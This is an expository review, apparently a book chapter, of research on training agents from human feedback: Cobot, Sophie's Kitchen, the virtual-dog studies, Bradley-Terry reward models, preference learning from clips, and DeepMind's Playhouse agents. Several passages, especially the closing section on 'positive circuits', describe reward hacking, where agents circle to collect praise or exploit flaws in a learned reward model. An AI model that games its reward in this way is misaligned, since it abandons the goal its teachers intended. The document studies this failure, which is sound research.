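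Cobot's designers had three reasons for learning each user's preferences separately instead of pooling everyone's feedback. First, who is in the room matters more than almost anything else about the situation, and a pooled learner would have had to learn this from the feedback. Second, they had fewer than 700 training examples a month. Adding the presence or absence of some 250 people to the description of each situation would have made learning far too slow, and users lose interest in training an agent that doesn't respond. Third, they expected a few enthusiasts to do most of the training. User M alone gave feedback on almost a fifth of the actions that received any, so a pooled Cobot would have leaned towards roll calls even when she was away.

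Suppose M and S are alone with Cobot and the program weights their policies equally. M's policy almost never comments on the room, so Cobot would comment about 19% of the time, half as often as under S's policy alone. It would start a roll call about half the time or more. Neither teacher would get the behavior she taught. Mixing the policies limits how much one teacher who gives a lot of feedback can impose on the others, but it can't reveal what the group would prefer if its members discussed it.

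For most users the learned policy stayed close to random, because they had given too little feedback to reveal a preference. For a few, the policy depended on the circumstances. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had just been several. User P followed Cobot to its home, where it was usually alone, and trained it there. His preferences there were apparently different from those he had in the Living Room, so a single number for how much he liked roll calls would have been wrong in at least one of the two rooms.

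### Rewarding what should happen next

Sophie's Kitchen is a simple video game in which a simulated robot, Sophie, has to learn to bake a cake. She stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and can turn, pick things up, put them down, or use one object on another. The objects are flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, and some of them, such as eggs in the oven, are disasters that end the attempt with a reward of −1.

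In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie to bake a cake, and paid them between $5 and $10 depending on how much of it she could then bake alone. Players dragged the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one, with values from −1 to 1. They could also click on an object first to show that the message was about it. The instructions described all of this as feedback and stated that players could not tell Sophie what to do. Sophie learned through ordinary Q-learning, which ignored the choice of object and treated each message as reward for what had just happened. All but one of the players taught her successfully.

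Many players tried to tell Sophie what to do anyway. For eight players, fewer than half of the object messages concerned the object she had last used. As a clearer test, Thomaz and colleagues looked at positive messages about an empty bowl or tray while it sat on the shelf in front of her. No step of the recipe puts an empty bowl back on the shelf, so such a message can hardly be praise for something she has done and makes sense only as a hint to pick the bowl up. Fifteen of the 18 players sent such messages.

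The learning rule credits the hint to the wrong action. Say Sophie has just put the spoon back on the shelf, and the teacher clicks on the bowl and drags the mouse all the way up, meaning that Sophie should turn to the bowl next. With the study's learning rate of 0.3 and all values starting at zero, the rule instead raises the value of putting the spoon back to 0.3.

The design probably encouraged this, because objects lit up under the mouse and the players had no other way to point. We therefore can't tell from the study how often people with a plain button press it in anticipation. But the intention was real, since several players said in interviews that they had used the messages to indicate the next object, or had tried to and found that it "didn't seem to be working".

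The players' rewards were also mostly positive (69.8% on average), and most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes. So some of the praise wasn't a judgement of her actions. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players were trying to keep her motivated, and some players said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Punishment may also have seemed pointless, because a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to it. The agent only acts differently the next time it reaches the same state, which may be much later, so players may have concluded that Sophie was ignoring them.

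Finally, the players changed how they taught as they worked out what kind of learner they had. Many stopped using object messages after noticing, correctly, that they worked no differently from ordinary ones. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training and averaged 0.77 for the whole session, although the researchers had expected a decline, as with Cobot. Several players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping.

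The two results conflict less than they seem to. Cobot's users were spending their free time in a chat room over several months, while Sophie's teachers had a single session, with money that depended on the result, and stopped when they thought she was ready. The comparison does rule out a fixed correction for declining feedback, because whether the rate rises or falls depends on the teacher's circumstances and on what the teacher believes about the learner.

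### Giving people a way to point

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal redesigned the game around these habits, adding a separate channel for hints. Sophie now paused before each action, and the teacher could right-click on an object to put a yellow square around it. If the teacher did, Sophie chose at random among the actions involving that object. Reward still came after the action. A hint therefore affected Sophie's next action without changing her estimate of the one she had just taken. Thomaz and Breazeal also added a third channel for general encouragement, mainly to see whether people wanted one, though the learning rule still treated those messages as ordinary reward.

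They also used Sophie's gaze to show the teacher the program's uncertainty. During the pause, she looked for one second at the object of each action whose estimated value was close to the best. A long look around meant that many actions were close. As her uncertainty fell, she stopped looking around and sped up.

The third change made Sophie respond to negative feedback by reversing her last action where she could, for example by putting down what she had just picked up. The teacher could then see at once that she had received the feedback.

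*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006), a companion to the first Sophie paper, reports a second user study in which the separate guidance channel significantly improved learning on several measures. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), drew on follow-up studies with 200 people. Guidance improved learning both for an expert who trained 20 agents under a strict protocol and for ordinary players. When Sophie's gaze revealed her uncertainty, people gave fewer hints if she had few options and more if she had many, which is when hints are most useful. Thomaz also found that treating negative feedback as a request to undo something made learning more efficient and robust.

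We'd expect a learner to do better when someone tells it which object to use, so the improvement doesn't prove that misread hints were doing much harm before. The gaze result is more interesting for interpreting feedback. Sophie's learning rule was the same with and without the gaze, but people taught her differently with it because they could see more of what she didn't know. The feedback an agent receives therefore depends partly on how the agent appears to the teacher.

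### The same step, judged against a different past

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this dependence more directly in the experiment that led them to design COACH. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, participants gave feedback by moving a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats), with 0 meaning "do nothing".

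The researchers scripted three walks for the dog, so it wasn't learning from the feedback. In the first two walks, one group saw a "bad" dog that cut straight across the green squares, another saw an "alright" dog that took a longer detour than necessary to avoid them, and the last saw a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third walk, every group saw the dog take the same detour as the "alright" dog. If people judged each step on its own merits, all three groups should have given similar feedback on the first step of that walk.

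| What the dog had done before | Mean feedback on the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares ("bad") | +9.8 | +24 |
| Taken the detour ("alright") | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Taken the best route ("good") | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward a step when it was an improvement and to punish the same step in the same situation when it wasn't. A reward model that takes in only the situation and the action cannot reproduce this difference.

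MacGlashan and colleagues read the result as support for treating feedback as an advantage, but only its broad pattern fits. An action's advantage is zero if the agent always takes it, so the owners of "alright" dogs, who saw the detour they had come to expect, should have left the slider near the middle. Instead, they gave the lowest average of any group. They may have been losing patience with a dog that wasn't improving, or telling it that a better route existed. Their average was not reliably different from that of the people with "good" dogs, so I wouldn't rely on which average was lower, but both were clearly below zero.

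The instructions may also have made the effect larger by encouraging participants to grade on a curve. The researchers told them in advance whether their dog was bad, alright or good, and showed them examples of all three. A teacher who forms her own impression over several lessons might show a weaker effect. Feedback also varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations above 20 points, so a program can't infer the dog's history from one person's slider rating.

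### A message or an incentive

Praise could influence a learner in two ways. The learner might want the praise itself, as it would a biscuit, and repeat whatever brought it. Or the learner might treat the praise as information, as when a child reasons that using the toilet must have been the right thing to do because her parents were so pleased. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) investigated which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach.

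They wrote down both. A reward-maximising learner treats feedback as reward to be added up over time, as in Q-learning. An action-signalling learner asks instead which policy the teacher is trying to teach. If π\* is that policy and h is everything that has happened so far, it calculates

P(π\* | h) ∝ P(π\*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π\*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π\*) × …

where P(π\*) is how plausible the policy seemed at the start, and each further factor is the chance that a teacher with that policy in mind would have given feedback f to action a in state s. Praise for a step makes every policy that includes the step more probable. More praise for the same step adds to the learner's confidence, but it doesn't make the step worth repeating for its own sake.

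The two learners would behave the same way on many tasks, so Ho and colleagues chose one where they would behave differently. A dog starts in the bottom left corner of a nine-tile grid and has to reach a house in the top right by going up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are a garden, which it must keep out of. A teacher who praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one may give the dog a net positive reward for walking in a circle, and a reward-maximising dog would then circle for ever, like the agent that taps the cup. Teachers should take care to avoid this if they think of praise as an incentive, but have no reason to if they think of it as a message.

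In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 single steps, covering every possible move on the grid. Each step used a different dog, so nobody was reacting to a dog's earlier steps. People responded on a slider that ran from a shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats. For 36 of the 39, the feedback gave at least one loop a positive total reward. On average, a six-step loop up the path and back through the garden earned a total of +1.20, on a scale where a single step could earn at most 1.

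Ho and colleagues also checked whether the teachers themselves thought the dog would see the circle as a profit. Twenty-five of the 39 said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by two rounds of praise than nothing, and the count of 36 was based on each person's own answers to such questions. The results were similar with purely physical and purely verbal rewards. The researchers gave half of 80 new participants a physical scale, from a shock through a tap and a rub to a biscuit, and the other half a verbal one. Profitable circles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

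These people used feedback in different ways, though. About fifteen of them marked actions as right or wrong, as the theory predicts. Another sixteen praised the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. Most of these sixteen had understood the task, since eleven of them mentioned going to the house when asked beforehand what the dog was to learn. Ho and colleagues think they may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the house for later. A program that takes each treat to mean "that was the correct move" would misinterpret the feedback from nearly half of this group of teachers.

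The next two experiments followed one dog over time, with scripted behaviour that improved until it was perfect. If people stopped praising each step as the dog mastered it, the incentive to go in circles would disappear by itself, and the feedback would look much more like an advantage. People withdrew about half of their praise. In the longer version, 41 people saw the dog complete the route perfectly for seven days running, and praise for the steps along the way fell from around 0.9 to around 0.43. By then the six-step loop no longer earned a clearly positive net reward, but a teacher who reported exact advantages would have stopped praising altogether. The interface may have kept praise slightly higher by asking for a response after every step, whereas Cobot's users could keep chatting without giving feedback.

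In the last three experiments, with 180 people each, the agents did learn. Each participant had ten simulated days to teach the route to one of six programs, four that maximised reward and two that looked for signals. People taught every type to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the signal-seeking programs all the way to the house. The reward-maximising programs tended to linger and collect praise. The result held when the programs stopped making random exploratory moves, and when the pupil was a four-year-old boy called Alex who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

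The reward-maximisers could be taught. Simulated teachers who rewarded only arrival at the goal and punished wandering got all six programs there. Human teachers could have done the same, and they could see from the loops that something was wrong, but they did not reduce their praise for the steps along the way. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly more of this praise to the programs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

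I find this persistence the most convincing part of the case. People might overlook a loophole in a questionnaire about 24 dogs, but they are less likely to overlook that the dog they keep rewarding is walking in circles. Still, the participants were online workers with ten short lessons, and nobody told them how the dog learned. Professional animal trainers might catch on faster. The signal-reading programs also had an easy task, because a nine-tile grid allows only 2,592 policies, few enough for a program to keep a probability for each. A robot in a real kitchen could not list every policy its teacher might have in mind.

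Later experiments on people's ideas about punishment support the same conclusion. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports that people expect a harmless punishment that gets its message across to work as well as one that hurts. This suggests that they don't think punishment works by being unpleasant.

Thinking of feedback as a message also helps explain the example of the dog on the detour, because which feedback is useful depends on what the learner already does. On this view, people can reward a step on Monday and punish the same step on Friday without being inconsistent. A program could in principle interpret both responses if it tracked what the teacher had seen in between.

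### Asking for feedback changes the answer

If people fall silent when they are content and speak up when it suits them, a designer might prefer to ask for feedback at regular intervals. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) used virtual reality to compare asking at regular intervals with letting people give feedback when they chose. The paper first reviewed 20 studies of robots learning from people's feedback. Studies that measured the feedback itself most often counted how much people gave, and only one study measured whether people felt safe.

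Participants wore a headset and worked at a sorting station in a virtual industrial workshop. For up to 15 minutes they sorted objects by colour while a humanoid robot brought them crates and carried the finished ones to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots. They also judged how the robot moved around others. A panel showed the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?", and they chose thumbs up or thumbs down. One group could open the panel at any time, while the other saw it after every third crate the robot delivered to the belt.

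The analysis covers 44 people, 23 who chose when to give judgements and 21 whom the system prompted. The first group averaged 5.24 judgements each and the second 9.22. (Whole numbers of judgements can't produce these averages with those group sizes, but they can if the sizes are swapped, so the paper has probably switched them somewhere.) The extra judgements didn't seem to add much burden, as the researchers found no credible difference in mental workload or in the time people spent on each answer.

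The prompted answers were also less informative. Ninety-three per cent of them were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones. At the end, everyone filled in an eight-item questionnaire about how safe they had felt. Among people who volunteered feedback, those who had felt less safe were more likely to have given a thumbs down. This relationship was much weaker among people who were prompted. The estimated difference in its strength was 1.0, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so there probably is a difference, but its size is very uncertain. The researchers also calculated how close the robot had come to a collision in the five seconds before each judgement. Volunteered feedback was at most slightly more closely related to this measure than prompted feedback was, and the interval for the difference, from −0.01 to 0.35, just includes zero.

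The likely explanation is timing. Someone who feels uneasy when a robot brushes past at the wrong moment may open the panel, if they can, while the feeling is fresh. If the system instead prompts them two crates later, they are judging a robot that is now behaving well. The amount of information in a judgement can therefore depend on how the system obtained it, so more judgements are not necessarily better.

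But the study's design put the prompted group at a disadvantage, as Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge. The panel appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve. It was also strange to answer "no" to the question, because the robots stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always technically sufficient. Prompts at random moments, with a question such as "Did that make you uncomfortable?", might have worked much better.

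The participants all came from the researchers' own institute, at its two sites in Germany, and people who work on AI safety may notice and report a robot's behavior differently from warehouse staff. The researchers also excluded four people who had given no feedback, which is reasonable for a study of what feedback contains. A system in use couldn't exclude such people, and would have to determine whether they had felt safe, hadn't noticed the robot's behavior, or were too busy sorting.

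A standard navigation program steered the robot throughout, so the robot learned nothing from these judgements. The experiment shows which feedback agreed better with a questionnaire, but not which would have trained a better robot. Five well-timed judgements might teach a robot more than nine polite ones, or they might be too few to learn from.

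## How are judgements of recorded behaviour turned into a reward function?

An agent that learns by trial and error may need millions of steps of practice, too many for people to judge. Researchers therefore train a reward model on a set of recordings that people have judged. But reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward at every step, and a judgement such as "this clip is better than that one" contains no numbers.

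### From preferences to numbers

The usual way to get the numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. Each item has a hidden score, its utility U, and the probability that a person prefers item A to item B depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

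If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a lead of about 174 Elo points.

To train a reward model, the program uses the formula in reverse to infer utilities from the teacher's choices. Suppose clip A shows the arm setting the cup on the table and clip B shows it dropping the cup. An untrained model gives both clips a utility of 0, so it predicts a 50% chance that the teacher will prefer A. When she chooses A, the program computes a penalty called the loss, −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to her actual choice. Here the loss is 0.69. If the program adjusts the network until A's utility is 1 higher than B's, the loss falls to 0.31. Had she chosen B, the same difference would have given a loss of 1.31. The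 better the model already predicts a comparison, the less that comparison changes it.

The size of a difference in utility therefore reflects how consistently people choose one item over another, not how much they care. Suppose the teacher always prefers an upright cup to a slightly tilted one, and an intact cup to a smashed one. Her choices are equally consistent in both cases, so they don't show that the second difference matters more to her. Liang, Lin and colleagues note in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of 114 methods, that utilities learned this way are good only for ranking items similar to those people have compared.

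### Learning from pairs of clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this model to recordings of agents in training. The items were clips one to two seconds long, and a clip's utility was the sum of the rewards that the network predicted for each moment in it. A judgement of a whole clip could therefore be used to learn a reward for each moment. If both clips show the arm reaching for the cup in the same way, the reaching adds the same amount to both sums, so the difference between them must come from something that only one clip contains, such as a firm grip.

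Training repeats three steps, which in practice all run at the same time:

1. The agent practises, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that the model currently predicts.
2. The software cuts clips from the recordings and shows a person two at a time. She picks the better one, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The program refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, and the agent carries on with the new rewards.

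A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs that the person couldn't judge. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips of an agent that was still acting at random. Comparisons then became gradually less frequent but continued throughout training, because an agent trained only on early comparisons can learn bizarre behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes, since a tired person sometimes hits the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. When the clips' total predicted rewards differ by 5, the plain formula gives the worse clip only a 0.7% chance of being chosen, so a single mistake would change the model a lot. They therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which raises that chance to 5.6% and reduces the effect of a mistake.

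To choose the questions, the researchers trained three networks on different random samples of the comparisons and asked about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, since a comparison that every network can already predict adds little information. On some tasks, this method worked less well than picking pairs at random.

### What 700 comparisons achieved

The first tests used eight simulated robot tasks, including a one-legged hopper, a walking "ant" and an arm that reaches for a dot. Each had a scripted reward that the agent never received. On most tasks, contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm compared 700 pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. For reference, the researchers also used a synthetic teacher, a program that always chose the clip with the higher scripted reward.

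With 700 synthetic comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the scripted reward. With 1,400, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success. Human comparisons were between 50% and 100% as useful as synthetic ones, depending on the task. But on the ant task they worked much better, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour clips in which the ant was standing upright.

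The human results come from a single run per task, while the other results average five. One of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the tasks. The contractors were also judging clips by somebody else's goal. For the hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by its height. So these tests show that comparisons can convey a goal that somebody has already written down, which is a useful check but not the purpose of the method.

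The backflip is a better example of that purpose, because anyone can recognise one but nobody had a formula for it. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the hopper could flip, land upright and do it again. With 800 comparisons, another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg. DeepMind (2017) said that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert could be enough in some cases, and gave backflips as an example, but the researchers themselves judged the clips for these new behaviours. The evidence of success is a set of videos, since there was no scripted reward to check against.

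Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. On the robot tasks, the model also learned much better from comparisons than from the true total reward of each clip, probably because the totals varied so widely. Single frames worked less well than clips and would have required many more comparisons. Longer clips gave the model more information per comparison but less per second of video.

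Human feedback and computing had comparable costs. In a second set of tests, on Atari video games, a day of computing cost about $25, and 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The games were harder to teach, though, and with human feedback the agent never got past the first level of the puzzle game Q*bert, possibly because short clips of it are confusing to watch.

### Open-ended requests in a playroom

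Two clips of the hopper are easy to compare because both show the same body attempting the same task. Clips of a household helper can be harder to compare because it has to handle whatever people ask for. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind addressed this problem in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their agent operated in the Playhouse, a simulated home with furniture and toys, where it could walk around, move objects and talk.

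Every episode had a setter and a solver. The setter, a person with an avatar in the house, gave the solver a task, such as building a tower of white objects, or asked a question, such as what colour a chest was. At first, people played both parts, and the researchers used behavioural cloning to train an agent to copy the human solvers. Then people set tasks for this agent in five-minute episodes. In some of them, a second person watched from the agent's viewpoint, took over its avatar when it was failing, finished the task and handed back control, so those recordings contain mistakes followed by corrections.

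Raters, who filled the third role, watched the recordings from the solver's viewpoint, moving backwards and forwards through the video, and marked moments of progress or regression. If the request was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck or entering the bedroom received a positive mark. Picking up something else, knocking things over or saying something irrelevant received a negative mark. Raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode.

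One person, the setter, gives the agent an instruction, and another rates the agent's behaviour. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example "Put the ball close to the box". The setter probably wants the ball next to the box, although putting it inside would strictly be closer. The rater has to work out what the setter meant, and most episodes had only one rater.

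### Why the raters didn't compare episodes

Suppose one episode shows an agent lining up yellow fruit while chatting about their colours, and another shows an agent looking for a boat in the pantry. Asking which is better makes little sense, because the first agent might have done an easy job badly and the second might have nearly finished a hard one.

Abramson and colleagues compare moments only within the same episode, a method they call inter-temporal Bradley-Terry modelling. If a rater puts a positive mark between an earlier moment and a later one, the method treats the later moment as preferred. If the mark is negative, it treats the earlier moment as preferred. The researchers don't compare separate episodes because two conversations would diverge after a few exchanges, despite starting from the same arrangement of the house. On a physical robot, even restoring that arrangement takes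 work.

Suppose the agent picks up the orange duck at 20 seconds and enters the bedroom at 40 seconds, and the rater marks both as progress. At 50 seconds it knocks over a lamp and gets a negative mark. The program can draw many pairs of moments from this one episode:

| Earlier moment | Later moment | Marks in between | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 30 s | one positive | the later moment is better |
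| 10 s | 45 s | two positive | the later moment is better |
| 45 s | 55 s | one negative | the earlier moment is better |
| 30 s | 55 s | one of each | nothing, as it skips the pair |
| 22 s | 35 s | none | the two are about equally good |

Let U₁ be the utility at the earlier moment and U₂ the utility at the later one. The loss for a pair is

- −ln σ(U₂ − U₁) if all the marks in between are positive
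- −ln σ(U₁ − U₂) if all of them are negative
- C × (U₂ − U₁)² if there are none, where C sets how much these pairs count

This is the form in the paper's appendix. The equation in the main text leaves out the minus sign and swaps the two utilities. It still pushes the utilities in the same direction as the appendix version, but it is confusing to read.

The network computes each utility from everything the solver has seen and heard so far in the episode, because the same image of a duck on a shelf may be a success or a failure, depending on what the setter asked for. Its input does not include earlier episodes, so if raters become stricter as agents improve, as the owners of the virtual dogs did, it will be trained on contradictory marks for similar behaviour.

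Unlike in any of the button methods, the absence of a mark here means that nothing important changed, so the utility should stay level. This is reasonable when a rater can take her time replaying the video, but if she overlooks a mistake, the model learns that the mistake was harmless.

The researchers also tried the more obvious approach of training a network to predict, at each time step, whether a rater would make a positive mark, a negative mark or none, and using its predictions as rewards. The resulting agent beat the imitator but did significantly worse than the agent trained with inter-temporal comparisons. This may be partly because predicting marks requires predicting exactly when a rater will click. A click that comes half a second late hardly affects a comparison of two moments, unless one of them falls within that half-second.

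### Marks, scores and whole attempts

Raters could instead have scored the agent's progress at every moment. Mao, Yu and colleagues argue in *ARM* (2026) that such scores are tiring to give and inconsistent, since people disagree about what counts as 40% done. For a robot that folds towels, they had people label stretches of video as progressing, regressing or stagnant. The robot then succeeded 99.4% of the time, although the researchers used the signal learned from these labels to decide which recorded actions it should copy, not as a reward for trial and error.

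*Grana* (2026), a paper on reward models for long robot tasks, measures the effort of two annotation methods. Twelve annotators worked through 100 recordings. Scoring progress directly took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and 76% of the annotations were acceptable. Marking where subtasks began and ended, and any stretches of poor execution, took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, and 90% of the annotations were acceptable.

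There is also evidence that comparisons within an attempt can teach a reward model more than comparisons between attempts. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) started with a model trained on successful simulated attempts, treating progress as rising with time from 0 to 1. Some models then also learned which of two whole attempts was better, while others learned to compare moments within an attempt, for example that a robot has made less progress just after dropping a cup than just before. On four tasks, agents trained with the within-attempt judgements averaged a success rate of 36.7% over the course of training, compared with 19.4% for those trained with whole-attempt preferences and 19.6% for those whose reward model had neither.

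When Nie and colleagues continued training on the within-attempt judgements alone, the model ordered more moments correctly, but its predictions ranged over only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences that small would give an agent little to learn from, so the time labels were needed to spread the predictions over a useful range. Their loss differs from the Bradley-Terry loss used for the Playhouse model, so that model may not have had the same problem.

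### Teaching the model to check the request

The solvers in the recordings were usually trying to do what the setter had asked, so a reward model could do fairly well by rewarding the agent for picking up any object. To discourage this, Abramson and colleagues created an artificial failure for each episode with a probability of 0.33, replacing either the setter's request with one from another episode or the solver's words with words spoken elsewhere. For example, if the replacement request is to count the chairs, a solver carrying a duck to the bedroom shows no progress.

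This method takes no further work from raters and is still in use. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) pairs videos of robots with instructions for other tasks and sets the progress in those videos to zero. But swapping instructions at random mostly produces obvious mismatches, and is less likely to produce the near misses that a person would care about, such as the right duck on the wrong shelf.

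The Playhouse model learned to judge answers as well as movements. When the researchers replaced the right answers in a recorded conversation with wrong ones, the reward turned negative. It was less negative for plausible wrong answers than for nonsense.

### Practising with a recorded person

The agent's reward at each step was the change in utility:

r = U(next moment) − U(this moment)

If picking up the duck raises the utility from 0.2 to 1.2, the agent receives a reward of 1. While it holds the duck and the utility stays the same, the reward is 0. If it then drops the duck and the utility falls to 0.4, the reward is −0.8. Before discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to the final utility minus the initial utility.

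This step makes the agent respond to the sizes of changes in utility, so it will accept a loss of 0.5 in one place for a gain of 0.8 in another. The raters' marks can't justify that trade, because they only put moments in order. The reward also has to fall when the agent undoes its own work, which reward models still handle poorly. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 systems for judging robot videos, including general-purpose AI models from late 2026, and none tracked losses of progress reliably.

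The agent also needed tasks far more often than real people could set them, so the researchers replayed old episodes. The program restored the house to its original arrangement and repeated the human setter's words and movements step by step, while the agent was free to act differently from the original solver.

However, a replayed setter can't react to the agent. If the agent asks "The white or the red one?", it gets whatever the setter said next in the original episode. Raters were instructed to mark that question as positive, so the reward model could encourage the agent to ask for clarification when the setter can't answer. Replay also limits the agent to requests that somebody has already made.

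The researchers first tried to fix this by training artificial setters to imitate human ones. Agents that practised with the artificial setters did as well with live people as agents that practised with recordings, but they did worse on a set of difficult requests, perhaps because the artificial setters rarely made such requests.

During practice, the agent learned through reinforcement learning while continuing to copy human solvers through behavioural cloning. A small penalty also discouraged it from straying too far from the imitator in its choices of when to speak. The results below therefore can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

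### How well the agent did

The predicted reward rose throughout training by a similar amount on episodes the agent had practised and on episodes it hadn't, so the agent had not merely memorised particular episodes. But the predicted reward could also rise if the agent had found a flaw in the reward model, which is why the other tests matter more.

One of these was a scripted test in which the agent had to put one named object next to another. Further imitation training had stopped helping, but adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. Another test used 162 situations from episodes in which people had tried to challenge the agent. The agent continued from each situation ten times, and people judged the recordings. The agent trained with reinforcement learning beat both the imitator and an imitator with more than twice as many adjustable parameters.

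In the most important test, people set tasks for the agent live, about 3.5 in each five-minute episode, and judged whether it had succeeded. It succeeded 89% of the time, which was 93% of the rate for human solvers in the same position (92% in some passages of the paper), so the humans must have succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent did significantly better than the imitator and finished sooner. Because the setter knows what she meant, her verdict is closer to the intention than a rater's guess, but it is still only a yes or no, and she may miss relevant details, such as a lamp on the floor behind her.

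The researchers also trained an agent with scripted rewards on six simple tests, such as lifting an object or naming its colour. It did well on those tests but poorly on the 162 situations with requests from real people, so choosing an agent by the scripted scores alone would have meant choosing the wrong one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, because this agent had practised six kinds of task with computer-generated instructions, while the agent trained with human feedback had practised everything people had thought to ask for. Scripted rewards might also produce a good agent if a programmer could write a reliable check for every request, but nobody can, which is why the researchers used human feedback.

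The gains were larger for moving and handling objects than for answering questions.

### When the agent outgrows its feedback

Raters can judge only what agents have done. A reward model trained on their judgements is reliable for behaviour similar to the recordings, but reinforcement learning then changes the agent's behaviour. Abramson and colleagues call such judgements local and say that people must keep supplying new ones as training continues.

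The researchers tried this on one task, building towers. People asked the imitator to build various towers in 55,000 episodes, raters marked the recordings, and the researchers trained a reward model and a new agent. People then asked the new agent to build towers in another 66,000 episodes. With the marks from both rounds, the researchers updated the reward model and trained a second agent. Each round produced an agent that built towers better, and the second agent scored higher than people did on the tower test.

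The second round had more data as well as more recent data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from marking the new agent's behaviour. Teaching one skill this way also takes a lot of human time. With 121,000 episodes of up to five minutes each, the setters may have spent as much as 10,000 hours in the house, not counting the raters' time.

More rounds would not necessarily correct short-sighted marks, because raters tend to judge what is happening at each moment and the method gives every mark equal weight. Suppose the setter wants the duck, which is in the kitchen, put on the bedroom shelf. The raters' instructions gave wandering into a room other than the bedroom as an example of a mistake, so a hurried rater might overlook why the agent was going to the kitchen and mark it down. If enough raters did so, the agent would learn to avoid the only route to the duck.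 Abramson and colleagues suggest collecting judgements of longer stretches of behaviour, but each episode would then yield fewer judgements, and the agent would have to work out which of its actions had led to each one.

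## Why can maximising a teacher's feedback produce the wrong behaviour?

A teacher judges one step, clip or moment at a time, but a reinforcement learning program maximises the sum of those judgements over a whole trajectory. The sum can be highest for behaviour that the teacher would reject if she saw all of it, even if she judged every step sensibly. A learned reward also contains mistakes, and a program that searches for high scores tends to find the mistakes that raise its score the most.

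### Loops that earn more than the goal

Suppose a robot stands three steps from a goal, and reaching the goal ends the episode. The teacher gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. With γ at 0.9, walking straight to the goal returns

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

Stepping forward and then back earns 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55, and each further lap counts for 0.81 as much as the one before. Doing this for ever returns

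0.55 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.89

The robot can do better still by taking one step forward and then pacing just short of the goal, which returns 1 + 0.9 × 2.89, or 3.61. With γ at 0.5, walking to the goal returns 1.75 and stepping forward and back forever returns 1.00, so the robot goes to the goal. The best policy changes from walking to the goal to pacing when γ rises above about 0.82.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem. It would mostly disappear if teachers punished a step back as hard as they praised a step forward, but people tend to praise more than they punish. A bigger reward at the goal may not help. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and a loop earns an average of 0.5 per step, repeating it forever is worth about 50, so reaching the goal would have to be worth about fifty presses of the button. If γ is 1, the loop's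 total reward is infinite, so no finite reward at the goal is big enough.

Knox and Stone first looked for such loops in the feedback of 19 people who taught TAMER the Mountain Car task. They turned each person's feedback into a fixed reward model and trained a learning program on it for 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps each. The final performance was the worst possible under all 19 models with γ at 1, and under 18 with γ at 0.99. Yet under every model the car collected more predicted approval per attempt with γ at 1 than with γ at 0. The researchers watched five of the cars trained with γ at 1, and each was repeating a circuit. The cars often drove well early in training before their performance collapsed, so a teacher who checked only the early attempts would have seen nothing wrong.

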